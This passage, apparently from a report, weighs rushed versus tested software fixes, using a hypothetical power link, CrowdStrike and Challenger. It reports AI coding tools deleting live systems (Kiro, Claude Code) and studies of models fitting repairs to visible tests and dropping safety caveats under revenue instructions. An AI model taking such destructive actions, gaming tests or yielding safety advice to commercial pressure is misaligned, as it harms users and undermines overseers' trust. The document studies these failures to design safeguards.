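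A recent flaw in OpenSSH, for example, let anyone log in to certain accounts on some systems by typing a long enough password. Attackers soon began using it, and on 9 November CISA gave agencies three days to deal with it. Hackaday advised updating the program, or at least turning off password logins. Turning them off takes little testing and blocks the attack while engineers check the update.

Temporary protection reduces q, the chance that waiting causes harm. In the cold spell example, each day without the power link has a 1% chance of causing a disaster. Immediate release has an expected cost of $40 million, while an unprotected ten-day hold has an expected cost of about $121 million, which accounts for the 0.5% chance that the tested fix still fails. If the owners could hire reserve power stations that brought the daily risk back down to 0.05%, the expected cost of holding would be $30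 million plus the price of the reserves. Holding would then be the best choice if the reserves cost less than $10 million.

This kind of protection also leaves time to find out whether the repair works. *Talos* (2017), a study of temporary workarounds, found nine flaws that developers took between two and six attempts to patch correctly. *Timing the Application of Security Patches for Optimal Uptime* (Beattie, Arnold and colleagues, 2002) weighs the risk of bugs in a new patch against the risk that attackers will benefit from delay. Adam Shostack, a co-author, later wrote that vendors replaced about one patch in six, mostly within 30 days (*Microsoft and Security*). A replaced patch may not have done any damage, so one in six is too high for p₀, but it suggests that hurried repairs often need a second try. The pressure to hurry has since grown. An executive at a security company told Reuters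 that emergency patches go into core infrastructure within hours, often without the full cycle of tests (The Straits Times, *Patching in the AI age may underlie some of the major tech*, 2026). However, only one of the November 2026 outages, at the National Security Agency, has been publicly linked to patching a flaw found with AI (Mother Jones, *It feels like everything is breaking, and it's not even hackers*, 2026).

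*To Patch, or not To Patch?* (2023) describes how office administrators look online for other people's experience of a patch before installing it, so its risk falls while they wait. The power-link operator cannot do this because nobody else will install a repair written for its link. If it waits without testing, it pays for the delay and learns nothing more about the repair.

That makes it important to spend the waiting time on real tests. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) advises organisations to measure how long patches take to reach every machine, and to work out which safeguards are critical and which are "the result of bureaucratic inertia". If three of the power link's ten days are spent waiting for a signature, the operator could save about $7.5 million by cutting that wait, without dropping any tests.

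### When the probabilities are guesses

The 4% chance of failure is only an estimate. The operator has no record of a thousand similar restarts to base it on, and the people supplying it have something to gain from it. An owner who wants the link running might put the chance at 2%, in which case testing saves only $15 million and the rule favours release. A nervous engineer might say 10%. Each can produce a precise-looking calculation to support the decision they already wanted.

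Forecasters with far better data also get it wrong. In February 2026, the incident-response association FIRST expected close to 60,000 CVEs that year, according to Computer Weekly. By June the forecast had risen to about 66,000 (Help Net Security, *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000*, 2026). The total passed 100,000 with more than six weeks of the year left. FIRST had also given a 10% chance of more than 118,000, so its range was much more useful than its central estimate.

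The operator can rely less on guesses by starting with the decision and working out which numbers would change it. Each row of the table changes one figure for the power link and keeps the others fixed.

| Quantity | Estimate | Holding stops paying if it is |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of failure before testing | 4% | below 3% |
| Chance of failure after testing | 0.5% | above 1.5% |
| Loss if the fix fails | $1 billion | below about $714 million |
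| Daily cost of waiting | $2 million | above $3 million |
| Length of the hold | 10 days | above 14 days |
| Daily chance that waiting causes harm | 0.05% | above about 0.15% |

Discussing whether the chance of failure is above 3% is easier than agreeing on its exact value. The table also shows that the case for holding is narrow. If the chance before testing were 3.5% and the daily cost $2.5 million, the two sides would be equal. When the estimates are this close, the operator has a reason outside the formula to prefer holding, because it can end a hold tomorrow but can't undo the damage from a failed restart, though this reason weakens as waiting becomes more dangerous.

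Break-even values don't stop people from skewing an estimate, because a manager who knows that the decision changes at 3% can adjust the estimate to get the answer they want. The best protection is to set the thresholds before a fault occurs, when neither side knows which decision those thresholds will favour, and to base them on facts that people can check. CISA's questions work this way, since no one applying them has to estimate the probability of an attack. For the power link, the grid operators' forecast of spare capacity could be used as a proxy for the danger of waiting. The owners and the operator might agree on a full ten-day hold while the forecast stays above a certain level, and a shorter set of tests if it falls below.

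Pressure can still affect how people read the facts. Someone might record a system as unreachable from outside when a contractor can still log in to it. A fixed threshold also won't suit every fault, so the operator needs a way to depart from it, with a written reason and a named person responsible. Engineers should write down their estimate of p₀ before anyone tells them what a day's delay costs. Over several years, the operator can check those estimates against results. If tests keep finding dangerous faults in 15% of the fixes to which engineers had given a 4% chance of having one, the next estimate should be higher.

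### When the loss is counted in lives

Suppose a blackout would kill 50 people, whether a failed restart or a shortage caused it. With the original estimates, testing prevents 1.75 deaths on average and waiting causes 0.25, so waiting to test saves a net 1.5 lives. In the cold spell, waiting causes about 4.8 deaths, more than testing prevents, so immediate release is safer. Comparing expected deaths therefore doesn't always favour caution, but in both cases it shows which choice is safer without considering revenue.

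Holding, the safer choice, costs $20 million in lost revenue, or about $13 million for each life it saves. American agencies commonly value the prevention of one death at somewhat more than $10 million when they assess new rules, so by that measure the hold would be close to the limit. But that value reflects what people will pay to reduce small risks spread over a large population, so it does not justify an operator exposing particular people to danger to save the same amount. The people living along the grid have not agreed to the risk and have received no share of the link's earnings.

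British safety law weights this comparison in favor of precaution. Since *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), an employer has had to take a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes, and the employer has to prove the disproportion. That test would probably still require a hold that cost somewhat more than its calculated benefit. The operator also couldn't justify an early restart by citing the $300 million contract, because losing the contract would not make the people near the grid safer.

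## Testing an AI-made fix and releasing it in stages

During the ten-day hold at the power link, the engineers need to reproduce the fault, limit what the AI tool can change, have someone independent review the repair, and test it under conditions like those it will face in service. They can then release the repair to a small part of the system, monitor it, and either extend the release or undo it. Owners in a hurry can shorten any of these steps, and the records often show which one they shortened.

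### Reproducing the fault

The engineers first make the old software fail on the laboratory replica of the controls. If the repaired software keeps running through the same disturbance that shut down the old version, they have some evidence that the repair addresses the right fault. Without this step, the new version may pass only because the test didn't trigger the fault.

Intermittent faults need more testing. Software that fails in one restart out of 200 will get through 60 restarts without failing about 74% of the time, so the engineers would learn little from 60 clean restarts about whether the new software is better than the old.

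An AI tool can write a test that reproduces the fault, but such a test may be poor at telling good repairs from bad ones. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment on 619 programming tasks. The best AI configuration wrote tests that failed on the faulty program and passed on the developers' own repair in about 59% of the tasks. Its tests also sorted a whole pool of other repairs correctly, as judged by each task's official tests, in only about 9% of the tasks.

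Engineers under pressure tend to skip reproducing the fault in the old software because the AI tool has already given them a convincing explanation of it. The test records then contain only runs of the new software. If engineers try for days and can't make the fault recur, they should state this in the release document, because the case for the repair then depends heavily on the tool's explanation.

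### Limiting what the tool may change

An AI tool can read fault logs and propose a repair without being able to install it. At the power link, the engineers can give the tool a copy of the control software, list the files it may edit, and keep the passwords for the live system to themselves. If a repair for a timing fault also alters the protection settings, the engineers will see this when they compare the changed files with the list.

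In December 2025, engineers at Amazon's cloud division, AWS, let its AI coding tool, Kiro, make changes to a live system. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises the *Financial Times* account, which relied on four people familiar with the matter. They said Kiro deleted and rebuilt the system's environment, interrupting a customer service for 13 hours. The tool had the same permissions as the engineer using it. AWS normally required a second person to approve such a change, but nobody had to approve this one.

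Amazon blamed "user error" and a wrongly configured role, and argued that the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand. It said the interruption affected only Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, and only in one of its 39 regions. It also said that no customer had enquired about the interruption. The newspaper reported a second incident involving another Amazon AI tool, but Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false".

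Operators can learn from the December case without deciding whether the tool or the access settings were to blame. Excessive permissions are dangerous whoever has them, and a tool that can use them in seconds leaves people little time to notice a mistake. Amazon responded by making peer review mandatory for access to live systems.

Nolan (2026) reports in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* that the programmer Alexey Grigorev lost a live database in a similar way. A setup mistake on his new laptop led Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, to erase his working website when it should only have removed duplicates. He recovered the data with help from AWS. He later wrote that by letting the tool make and carry out every change, he had removed the checks that should have prevented the deletion.

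Amazon was also encouraging its engineers to use AI tools, particularly Kiro. In an internal memo described in Reuters' *Amazon pushes in-house AI coding tool Kiro over competitors', memo shows* (2025), the company told them it did not plan to support additional AI coding tools from other firms. It wanted 80% of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week, according to Telecomlive's *Amazon wants 80% of its developers to use AI for coding*, which cites the *Financial Times*. No published evidence connects this target to the December interruption, but such a target rewards use of the tool whether or not the safeguards are ready.

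Limits on access are the easiest safeguard to drop during an outage, because someone can grant wider permissions in a minute and promise to withdraw them later. The access log will show any permissions that outlasted the emergency and any change approved by the engineer whose own AI tool made it.

### Finding an independent reviewer

A reviewer who did not help write the fix may notice what its makers missed. Review is also tempting to shorten, because a quick approval looks the same on a checklist as a careful one.

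The software company that He and colleagues studied reached its target of doubling output in the tenth month, although the researchers attribute only about a 1.5-times gain to AI in their main estimate. The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three changes a month while approving roughly twice as many as before without comment, so a smaller share of the changes they reviewed received comments. Automated review rose from about 19% of changes to 84%, and late in the study the company began letting some changes through on automated approval.

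Changes labelled as AI-written also took about 20% longer than comparable changes to go from first human review to acceptance. A manager who wants faster releases will therefore look first at the review stage. He et al. recommend deciding in advance which changes may go ahead without human review, and setting targets for the depth of review as well as for output. At the power link, every change to the control software should require human review. If a reviewer approved a long repair within minutes and left no comments, someone should ask what they checked, although the reviewer may have followed the work from the beginning.

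Independent review should cover an AI tool's advice as well as its code. In March 2026 Amazon's retail business held a meeting about its recent outages. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the website had four serious incidents in one week, including a six-hour failure that kept shoppers from checking out. Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) quotes a briefing note that listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors in a trend of incidents. According to the *Financial Times*, someone deleted that reference before the meeting.

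Amazon replied that the meeting was routine and that none of the incidents involved AI-written code. In one incident, an engineer followed wrong advice that an AI tool drew from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon attributed the damage to its own systems, which let a user's error spread too far. It also denied adding new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools. NDTV, citing *Business Insider*, reported a 90-day "code safety reset" that required two reviews for changes to 335 important systems. Both accounts can be true if the rule applied to all changes, whether or not AI helped make them.

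Outsiders can't tell how much AI contributed to these outages. Amazon has the full incident records but also sells AI tools, while reporters saw internal documents but may not have seen the complete investigations. If Amazon's account is right, a second person who checked the wiki page might have prevented the one incident that involved AI.

### When an AI tool checks its own work

The power link's owners might suggest having the AI tool test its own repair overnight, which would catch some mistakes. But if the tool has misdiagnosed the fault, it may base both the repair and the tests on the same error.

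Wu and colleagues describe an experiment with two older models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, on 449 programming tasks. Among repairs that passed AI-written tests, 22% of Claude's and 33% of GPT-4o's failed tests that the researchers had kept hidden. When the models revised their repairs in response to the AI-written tests, more repairs passed those tests, but the share of passing repairs that failed the hidden tests rose to about 25% and 36%. The models had partly fitted their repairs to the tests they could see. Wu and colleagues cite earlier work that found the same problem in repairs by novice programmers.

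The engineers can reduce this danger by asking someone who has not seen the repair to write tests from the system's requirements. They should keep those tests and their results away from the tool until it has finished. If the tool revises its repair in response to a failed test, that test is no longer independent evidence, and the engineers need another.

An AI tool's assessment of a repair may also depend on its instructions. In *The Missing Red Line*, Petrova and Burden (2026) tested eight models as sales assistants in situations where the most profitable product could harm the customer. They tested each of 32 situations at five levels of commercial instruction, from neutral to extreme, making 160 scenarios. At the extreme level, they told the model that revenue was the only measure and that it should leave out any caveat that might make the customer hesitate.

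Another AI model scored the conversations from 1 to 10 for harmful compliance, and the researchers counted 7 or more as a catastrophic failure. Under the strongest instruction, Claude Opus 4.5 failed in none of the scenarios, GPT-5.2 failed in 2%, and the other six failed in 17% to 41%. In one case, a model told a customer with diabetes that a high-sugar supplement was safe for them. No model became significantly more careful as the possible harm grew, and five became more compliant.

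The tests were simulated sales conversations in English, with an AI model playing the customer, and none involved repairing a control system. Newer models have since superseded the ones tested. The results therefore only suggest that an AI tool's own safety advice may weaken if its instructions stress revenue or speed. The models also differed widely, which shows that this weakening isn't inevitable.

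At the power link, somebody may have told the tool to restore service as quickly as possible. The engineers should save those instructions with the test records and can ask the tool to assess the repair again without mentioning the deadline. If the second assessment contains warnings that the first left out, the engineers should not rely heavily on either assessment until a person has checked both.

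### Testing in conditions like those of service

Even tests that people wrote can be too weak. Researchers often compare AI coding systems on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks from real open-source projects. A repair counts as successful if it passes the project's tests. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) wrote stronger tests and applied them to 11,041 repairs by 30 leading AI systems. All of those repairs had passed the original tests, but 2,184 (about 20%) failed the new ones.

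One task involved passing a database password to another program that accepts only text. The original test used a password made of letters, so 25 repairs passed even though they would fail on a password stored as a number. A reviewer could easily miss that mistake, because the code works for almost every password anyone would try.

The 20% figure is uncertain because a strict test can also reject a correct repair that works differently from the original developers' version. Wu and colleagues point out that Yu's team found overly strict new tests in 53 of the 500 tasks and had to revise or remove them. In another audit, PatchDiff, researchers examined 877 AI repairs that had passed the usual tests. When the researchers ran all the developers' tests, 68 repairs failed, and 260 behaved differently from the developers' repair in some situation. The researchers inspected 77 of those 260 by hand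 and judged 22 wrong and four correct, but could not decide about the other 51. The share of wrong repairs is therefore unclear, but the 68 failures alone are about 8% of the total, which would be far too many for a safety-critical system.

For the power link, the engineers should run the replica through the kinds of disturbance the two grids experience, such as a cold evening with little spare power, a faulty sensor, and a voltage drop during the restart itself. They also have to check the test equipment. Wu and colleagues recall an early study of automatic repair in which the program under repair helped determine whether it passed its own tests. If the repaired control software reports whether the link stayed stable, a separate instrument should confirm the result.

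Tests of rare conditions often take the longest to set up, so a team that is short of time tends to drop them. A reviewer can look for missing tests by comparing the list of hazards with the list of conditions tested. They should also check what happened to failed runs. If engineers labelled a failure as an equipment problem and repeated the test until it passed, the final report may show a perfect record even if the fix caused the failure.

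### How many clean trials are enough

Suppose the repaired software fails in a fraction p of trials, where a trial is one simulated restart with a realistic disturbance. The chance that n independent trials all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For a small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is approximately

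p = 3/n

If the engineers want a bound of 0.5%, they need about 600 trials without a failure. Each trial takes 24 minutes, so one test rig running day and night needs ten days to complete them. The testing time is the same whether the AI tool wrote the repair in twenty minutes or a programmer spent a month on it.

| Trials with no failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Time on one rig |
| --- | --- | --- |
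| 60 | about 5% | 1 day |
| 300 | about 1% | 5 days |
| 600 | about 0.5% | 10 days |
| 3,000 | about 0.1% | 50 days |
| 30,000 | about 0.01% | 500 days |

A second rig would cut the ten days to five, which may be the best thing an impatient owner could pay for.

After 600 clean trials, the engineers know that a repair with a 0.5% failure rate would have had only about a 5% chance of passing them all. That makes 0.5% an upper bound on the failure rate rather than an estimate of it. The true rate could be zero, or it could be 0.4%, since a repair that bad would pass all 600 trials about 9% of the time. The result also doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the rate is below 0.5%, because that chance depends on how reliable such repairs usually are as well. The earlier cost comparison used 0.5% as an estimate of the risk left after testing. If the engineers use the bound in its place, they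 will probably overstate the remaining risk and so understate what the tests achieved.

The bound also applies to each trial separately. If the link faces 20 serious disturbances a year and the software fails in 0.5% of them, the chance of at least one failure in a year is nearly 10%. Engineers therefore need a lower bound for a year of service than for a single restart.

The formula holds only if the trials are independent and representative. Running the same disturbance 600 times on software that always responds the same way gives little more information than running it once. The engineers need to vary the conditions so that each occurs roughly as often as it does on the real grids. They should also test the most dangerous conditions they can think of, because those are more likely to expose a fault, but count those runs separately.

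If one of the 600 trials fails, the bound rises to about 0.8%, and it would take about 950 trials in total, with no further failure, to bring it back to 0.5%. In practice the engineers would correct the software, which makes it a new repair, so the count should start again from zero. A manager who has already promised a restart date will want to keep counting the earlier trials. The version number beside each result will show whether the count includes trials of the earlier repair.

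### Failures too rare to test for

Some failures must be so rare that no test could last long enough to confirm it. Aviation authorities expect a catastrophic failure of an airliner's critical systems to happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. To show this by the 3/n rule, engineers would need three billion hours of failure-free testing, or about 340,000 years on one rig.

*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) shows that someone who starts with no opinion about a program, and then sees it run for some period without failing, should give it only about an even chance of surviving another period of the same length. A thousand hours of testing without a failure supports reasonable confidence that the program will run for a few more hours without failing, but hardly any that it will run for a million. Anyone who is confident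 of a million failure-free hours after the test must have been almost as confident before it.

They also considered other evidence, such as mathematical proof, good development methods, experience with similar products, and running several different versions of a program together. Each could add some confidence, but they concluded that none could support a claim of one failure in a billion hours for complex software. They advised caution about building systems that depend on such a claim being true.

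The power link's operator can follow that advice by backing up the repaired software with a simple, separate protection device that disconnects the link if the current or voltage leaves its safe range. A serious accident would then usually require both the software and the device to fail, so engineers can test each to a much lower standard. They can't simply multiply the two failure rates, though, because a single cause, such as a flood or a wrong setting, could disable both.

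### Releasing to a small part first

Even the best laboratory differs from real service in some way, so tests can miss faults. In a staged release, the operator puts a change into a small part of the system first and extends it to the rest only if no fault appears. This can limit the harm from a fault that testing missed.

On 19 July 2024 the American security company CrowdStrike sent an update to Windows computers running its Falcon security program. CrowdStrike did not use an AI tool to make it. Falcon uses small content files that describe new kinds of attack. The new file made Falcon look for a 21st piece of information when it had received only 20, so it read memory it should not have touched and Windows crashed. Microsoft estimated that the fault affected 8.5 million computers. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, hospitals postponed treatment, and some American emergency call centres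 lost service.

CrowdStrike's reviews in 2024 described several missed chances to catch the fault. The company's automatic checker contained an error and approved the file. The company also relied partly on the record of similar files, which had worked since March. Customers could delay new versions of the program until others had tried them, but content files went to everyone at once. CrowdStrike sent these files quickly because a computer without the latest one may be open to a new attack.

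A short first stage would still have prevented most of the damage. If CrowdStrike had sent the file to 1% of those computers and waited an hour, only about 85,000 would have crashed. After the failure, the company began releasing content files in stages and gave customers more control over when they received them.

The 3/n rule also gives a minimum size for the first stage. If a fault affects one computer in 1,000, the first group needs about 3,000 computers to have a 95% chance of including at least one that fails. The group also has to resemble the rest of the computers, because a trial on the company's own office laptops might miss a fault that appears only on an old hospital workstation.

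Staged release works best against faults that appear quickly and affect many machines, as CrowdStrike's did. It can miss several other kinds:

- A slow or dormant fault may appear long after the release is complete, like the one that stayed hidden in Microsoft's mail servers for more than three months.
- A fault that depends on heavy traffic may never appear while only a few machines have the change.
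- A fault that needs a rare event, such as the coldest evening of the winter, will stay hidden if the first stage takes place in October.
- A fault may arise only when most machines run the new version and interact with one another.

Staging the release is also harder for the power link because there is only one, but the operator can start it at low power. At a tenth of its capacity, a sudden shutdown would take a tenth as much electricity from the receiving grid, and the grid's reserves could probably cover the loss. Many large links also have two circuits that can run separately, so the engineers could restart one and leave the other off. A staged restart may be easier to agree on than a full hold because the owners would earn some revenue while the possible loss stayed small. The laboratory tests would still be needed because a control fault could disturb both grids even at low power.

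An owner who accepts a staged release may still press for a larger first stage. The written plan might limit the first stage to 10% of capacity, while the operating log records 60% on the first morning.

### Watching, widening and going back

During each stage, the engineers need to watch for complete failures and for early signs of a fault that could later cause a shutdown. At the power link, they might record how long the controls take to settle after a disturbance, how often the controls switch to a backup, and how many alarms the staff have to clear by hand. The engineers should write down the normal ranges beforehand, because people who want the release to succeed will find it easy to explain away an odd reading.

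A period without failures is weaker evidence than it seems. The 3/n rule works for days as well as trials, so 30 days without a failure give an upper bound of about one failure every ten days, which rules out little more than a very bad repair. The monitoring period also has to include events that could expose the fault. A week with no disturbances on either grid adds very little evidence, even if it counts toward the planned monitoring time.

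Pressure at this point is usually a request to widen the release early because nothing has gone wrong. The operator can agree in advance on conditions for the next stage, for example that the link must ride through five disturbances of a certain size and every reading must stay within its range. If someone then brings the date forward, the record will show that the release widened before all the conditions were met. It may also show that someone loosened alarm limits during the watch. Loosening a badly set limit can be legitimate, but an engineer outside the project should approve it.

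The operator also needs a way to return to the previous version, which engineers call rollback. CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty file after 78 minutes, but many crashed computers could not stay running long enough to receive the correction. Technicians had to repair them one at a time, often by hand. Rollback therefore shouldn't depend on the part that may have failed. The power link's engineers could keep the previous software on a separate controller and practise switching to it before the restart.

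In their case, the previous software has the fault that shut the link down, so rolling back may mean running at low power under close watch or switching the link off again. The owners need to know this before the restart, or they may expect a rollback to restore full service. The staff on duty should be able to order a rollback without calling the owners. If the plan requires an owner's representative to approve it, the people who lose revenue during a shutdown can delay the rollback while the fault spreads.

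## Objecting when ordered to proceed

Even when an operator has a sound test plan and a staged restart, its engineers may be ordered to skip both. They then have to object in a way that reaches someone able to stop the release. On the night before the space shuttle *Challenger*'s last launch, engineers argued for hours against launching but failed to stop it. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (the Rogers Commission) questioned the main participants under oath, so the record shows where their objection failed to get through.

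### The night before the launch

Morton Thiokol built the shuttle's two booster rockets in segments. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint between segments against hot gas. The joint opened slightly at ignition, and the rings had to move into the gap within a fraction of a second. Gas had damaged rings on earlier flights, so in July 1985 NASA placed a formal constraint on further launches. Its booster manager, Lawrence Mulloy, waived the constraint six times in a row.

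On the afternoon of 27 January 1986, Thiokol's engineers in Utah learned that the temperature at the launch site might fall to 18°F (−8°C) overnight. They expected the O-rings to be at about 29°F at launch. The coldest O-rings on any earlier flight had been at 53°F (12°C). According to Boisjoly's *Telecon Meeting*, the engineers had less than an hour to prepare 14 charts for a conference call with NASA.

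Roger Boisjoly, Thiokol's specialist on the seals, told NASA that cold rubber would be harder and slower to move. He later compared sealing a joint with it to pushing a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. The backup ring would probably work during the first 170 milliseconds after ignition but probably not after 330, so if the main ring moved too slowly, the joint might have no seal. His best evidence came from the 53°F flight, after which he had found jet-black grease between the rings, a sign that hot gas had got past the main ring.

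NASA officials found gaps in this argument. Gas had also leaked on a flight at 75°F. Four motors tested at 47 to 52°F had not leaked, although workers had repaired the putty in their joints before firing them. The officials asked Boisjoly several times to quantify the danger. He could not, and said he had been trying to get more data since October. Bob Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, recommended waiting until the rings reached 53°F.

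Mulloy called the data inconclusive. He objected that Thiokol was inventing a launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights without one, and that a 53°F limit might keep the shuttle on the ground until April. (He may have made the remark about April only to colleagues in Florida.) George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice.

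The charts focused on flights with damaged rings and left out most of the undamaged ones, which made the engineers' case look weaker than it was. The Rogers Commission later compared all the flights. Heat had damaged rings on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 at 66°F or above. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with damage was about one in 300. Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* recounts the statistician Edward Tufte's argument that a full comparison could have changed the decision. Boisjoly and several co-authors later replied that the engineers did not have all those temperatures that evening.

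Joe Kilminster, who ran Thiokol's booster programme, asked for five minutes off the call, and the break lasted half an hour. Jerry Mason, the general manager, said they had to make a management decision. Arnie Thompson, an engineer, sketched the joint again, and Boisjoly put photographs of the blackened grease in front of the managers. Both stopped when they felt nobody was listening. Mason then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and the four senior managers decided to recommend launching.

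Thiokol's managers reasoned that an O-ring could still seal with about three times the worst erosion found on an earlier cold flight, and that the backup ring would seal if the main one did not. Neither point addressed the engineers' concern about whether cold rings would move in time to seal.

At about 11 p.m. Kilminster read out the new recommendation. NASA's shuttle projects manager, Stanley Reinartz, asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, kept arguing against the launch in person. He told the NASA managers there that he would not want to explain this launch to a board of inquiry. They said they would pass on his concerns in an advisory capacity, but the officials who controlled the launch never heard about the engineers' objection. *Challenger* took off the next morning. Hot gas burned through a joint in the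 right-hand booster, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, killing all seven people aboard.

### Did Thiokol trade safety for its contract?

Thiokol had been the only supplier of these motors since 1973, and NASA was considering another. Socolar (1986) told Congress in *NASA's Shuttle Booster Rocket Motor Procurement* that NASA had announced the terms for a second supplier to four rival firms on 21 January, a week before the launch. Thiokol was then negotiating an order for 120 to 180 motors. The terms reserved at least half of the following order for Thiokol, and NASA would not pay a rival's start-up costs, which the four firms estimated at $52 million to $101 million.

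The Los Angeles Times' *NASA, Thiokol in Contract Talks at Time of Blast* reported that analysts valued the work at $300 million to $400 million a year. A NASA manager told the newspaper that Thiokol disliked the prospect of competition, which had helped to lower its price. Thiokol's spokesman replied that a rival would need at least five years to start taking business from it. No published testimony shows NASA telling Thiokol that it would lose work if it recommended a delay, so any threat to replace it was implicit.

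The Rogers Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers reversed their position, at Marshall's urging and against their engineers' views, "to accommodate a major customer". *The "Cog in the Machine" Manifesto* (Allinson, 1998) goes further and calls the launch an irresponsible choice by people who did not put safety first.

Much of the testimony fits this reading. Thiokol's managers had supported the engineers before the call. After an important customer showed its displeasure, they changed their minds within half an hour, without any new measurements of how cold rings behaved. They also left the engineers out of the final decision. Boisjoly recalls Mason quietly asking the other managers whether he was the only one who wanted to fly.

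Diane Vaughan reached a different conclusion after working through NASA's archives. In *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* (Vaughan, 1998), she calls the launch a "mistake, not misconduct". She accepts that production pressure was critical, but she found that managers whom the Commission had accused of breaking rules had followed them. Over the preceding years, normalisation of deviance had made O-ring damage seem acceptable.

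Lund's testimony supports her. He told the Commission that Thiokol had always had to prove to Marshall that it was ready to fly, but that evening he and his colleagues were trying to prove that the motor would fail, and they couldn't. He said he recognised the reversal only several days later. Hardy's refusal to launch over Thiokol's objection also makes a deliberate plan to ignore danger less likely. An explosion threatened Thiokol's contract far more than a short delay did, so a manager who believed the engineers and cared only about the contract had good reason to wait.

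We cannot tell from the testimony what the four managers privately thought. Mason said NASA's comments made little difference to him, but he had an obvious interest in saying so. Most likely, the managers believed the launch was safe, and their wish to satisfy NASA made ambiguous data look more reassuring. Allinson's best argument holds whatever their motives were. He points out that obeying the reporting rules did not excuse Marshall's managers for keeping the dispute from senior officials, who testified that they would have stopped the launch.

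An engineer ordered to proceed should recognize that the manager may be sincere, and ask for the missing evidence instead of alleging greed. A sincere manager can respond to that request, but an accusation will probably end the conversation.

### Making an objection hard to lose

Suppose the owners of the power link want it back in service by morning. The replica has run for eight hours, long enough for 20 trials of the repaired software. An engineer could write to the manager who ordered the restart:

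> Our release rule requires 600 clean trials, and we have completed 20. I object to restarting the link until the rest are done. Please reply in writing before the restart, with the evidence that 20 trials are enough and the name of the person who accepts the risk. I am copying this to the independent engineer.

The note begins with a release condition that the firm has not met. Anyone can check the number of trials, and the engineer does not have to prove that the link will fail. Twenty clean trials cannot rule out a failure rate as high as about 14%. Thiokol's engineers had no such condition ready, and the 53°F limit they proposed looked like a new rule. McDonald tried a better argument, that Thiokol had qualified the motor only for 40 to 90°F. Mulloy replied that the 40°F limit applied to the bulk of the propellant, which cooled slowly, not to the O-rings. Managers can dispute an ambiguous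 condition in this way, and even a clear one fails if they routinely waive it.

The objection needs to be in writing because spoken doubts soften as people repeat them. After the first call that afternoon, one Marshall manager thought Thiokol wanted a delay, while Reinartz thought it was only raising questions. By 5 a.m. the director of Marshall had heard that some people at Thiokol had been concerned and that the matter was resolved. But even a written objection can stall with the person who least wants to forward it. Boisjoly had sent Lund a memo about the seals six months earlier, and the engineers' charts recommended against launching, but the officials who made the final decision saw neither.

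Barkett and colleagues recommend that organisations require a written response to every safety objection. NASA did ask for Thiokol's new recommendation in writing, and Kilminster signed it. In it he conceded that the rings would be 20°F colder than on any earlier flight, harder, and slower to seat, but he recommended launching anyway. Boisjoly recalls that NASA asked no probing questions. A written reply helps only if the objector, or someone independent, reads it before the release and can point out what it leaves unanswered. Otherwise a manager can satisfy the requirement with a paragraph of reassurance.

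Naming the person who accepts the risk makes it harder for everyone to rely on someone else. Thiokol's managers deferred to a customer who seemed sure of the data, while NASA's managers relied on the contractor's signature. McDonald declined to sign the recommendation, so Kilminster signed it. But signing can become a formality, particularly if the signatory has seen only a summary. The power link's form should state the risk plainly, for example "I accept a restart after 20 of the 600 required trials", and the signatory should have the authority to order a hold.

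The engineer also copies the note to someone outside the chain of managers under pressure. Mulloy and Reinartz treated the seals as a matter for their own level. That evening they told the shuttle programme's manager about the weather for the recovery ships but not about the argument with Thiokol. An outsider may still fail to act. Barkett and colleagues note that FAA managers overruled their own engineers who had raised concerns about the 737 MAX. The outsider may also ask the same managers for a briefing and be told that the problem is solved. It helps to agree on a contact before any dispute, with a phone number that someone answers at night, and to tell that person directly if the objection still stands.

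Thiokol's engineers missed a last chance to object when Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed. Boisjoly later explained that he had already given his view and accepted management's right to take an engineer's advice and then decide. An engineer can accept that right and still object when asked.

### Authority to stop work

Some employers let any worker halt a dangerous job, an arrangement called stop-work authority. American rules have required it on offshore oil and gas facilities since 2013. Anyone who sees an imminent risk of death, serious injury or significant environmental harm can stop the activity without fear of reprisal. A designated person decides when work may resume and must record the decision in writing.

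Workers who have the authority to stop unsafe work may not feel able to use it. Workers on the *Deepwater Horizon* had that authority before the rig exploded in 2010. In a survey a few weeks before the explosion, 46% of the crew members surveyed thought some of their colleagues feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations, according to the presidential commission on the disaster. The same survey rated the rig relatively strong in many aspects of safety management.

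Stop-work rules also suit visible dangers, such as a worker standing under a heavy load. An engineer who thinks a software test is incomplete may not be able to show that the danger is imminent, and the command to restart may come from a control room in another city. The power-link firm could set its controls to accept new software only with a release key from the test laboratory. The engineers could then keep the key until the tests were complete, without having to interrupt anyone, although this protection disappears if a manager holds a spare.

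### Why managers sometimes overrule engineers

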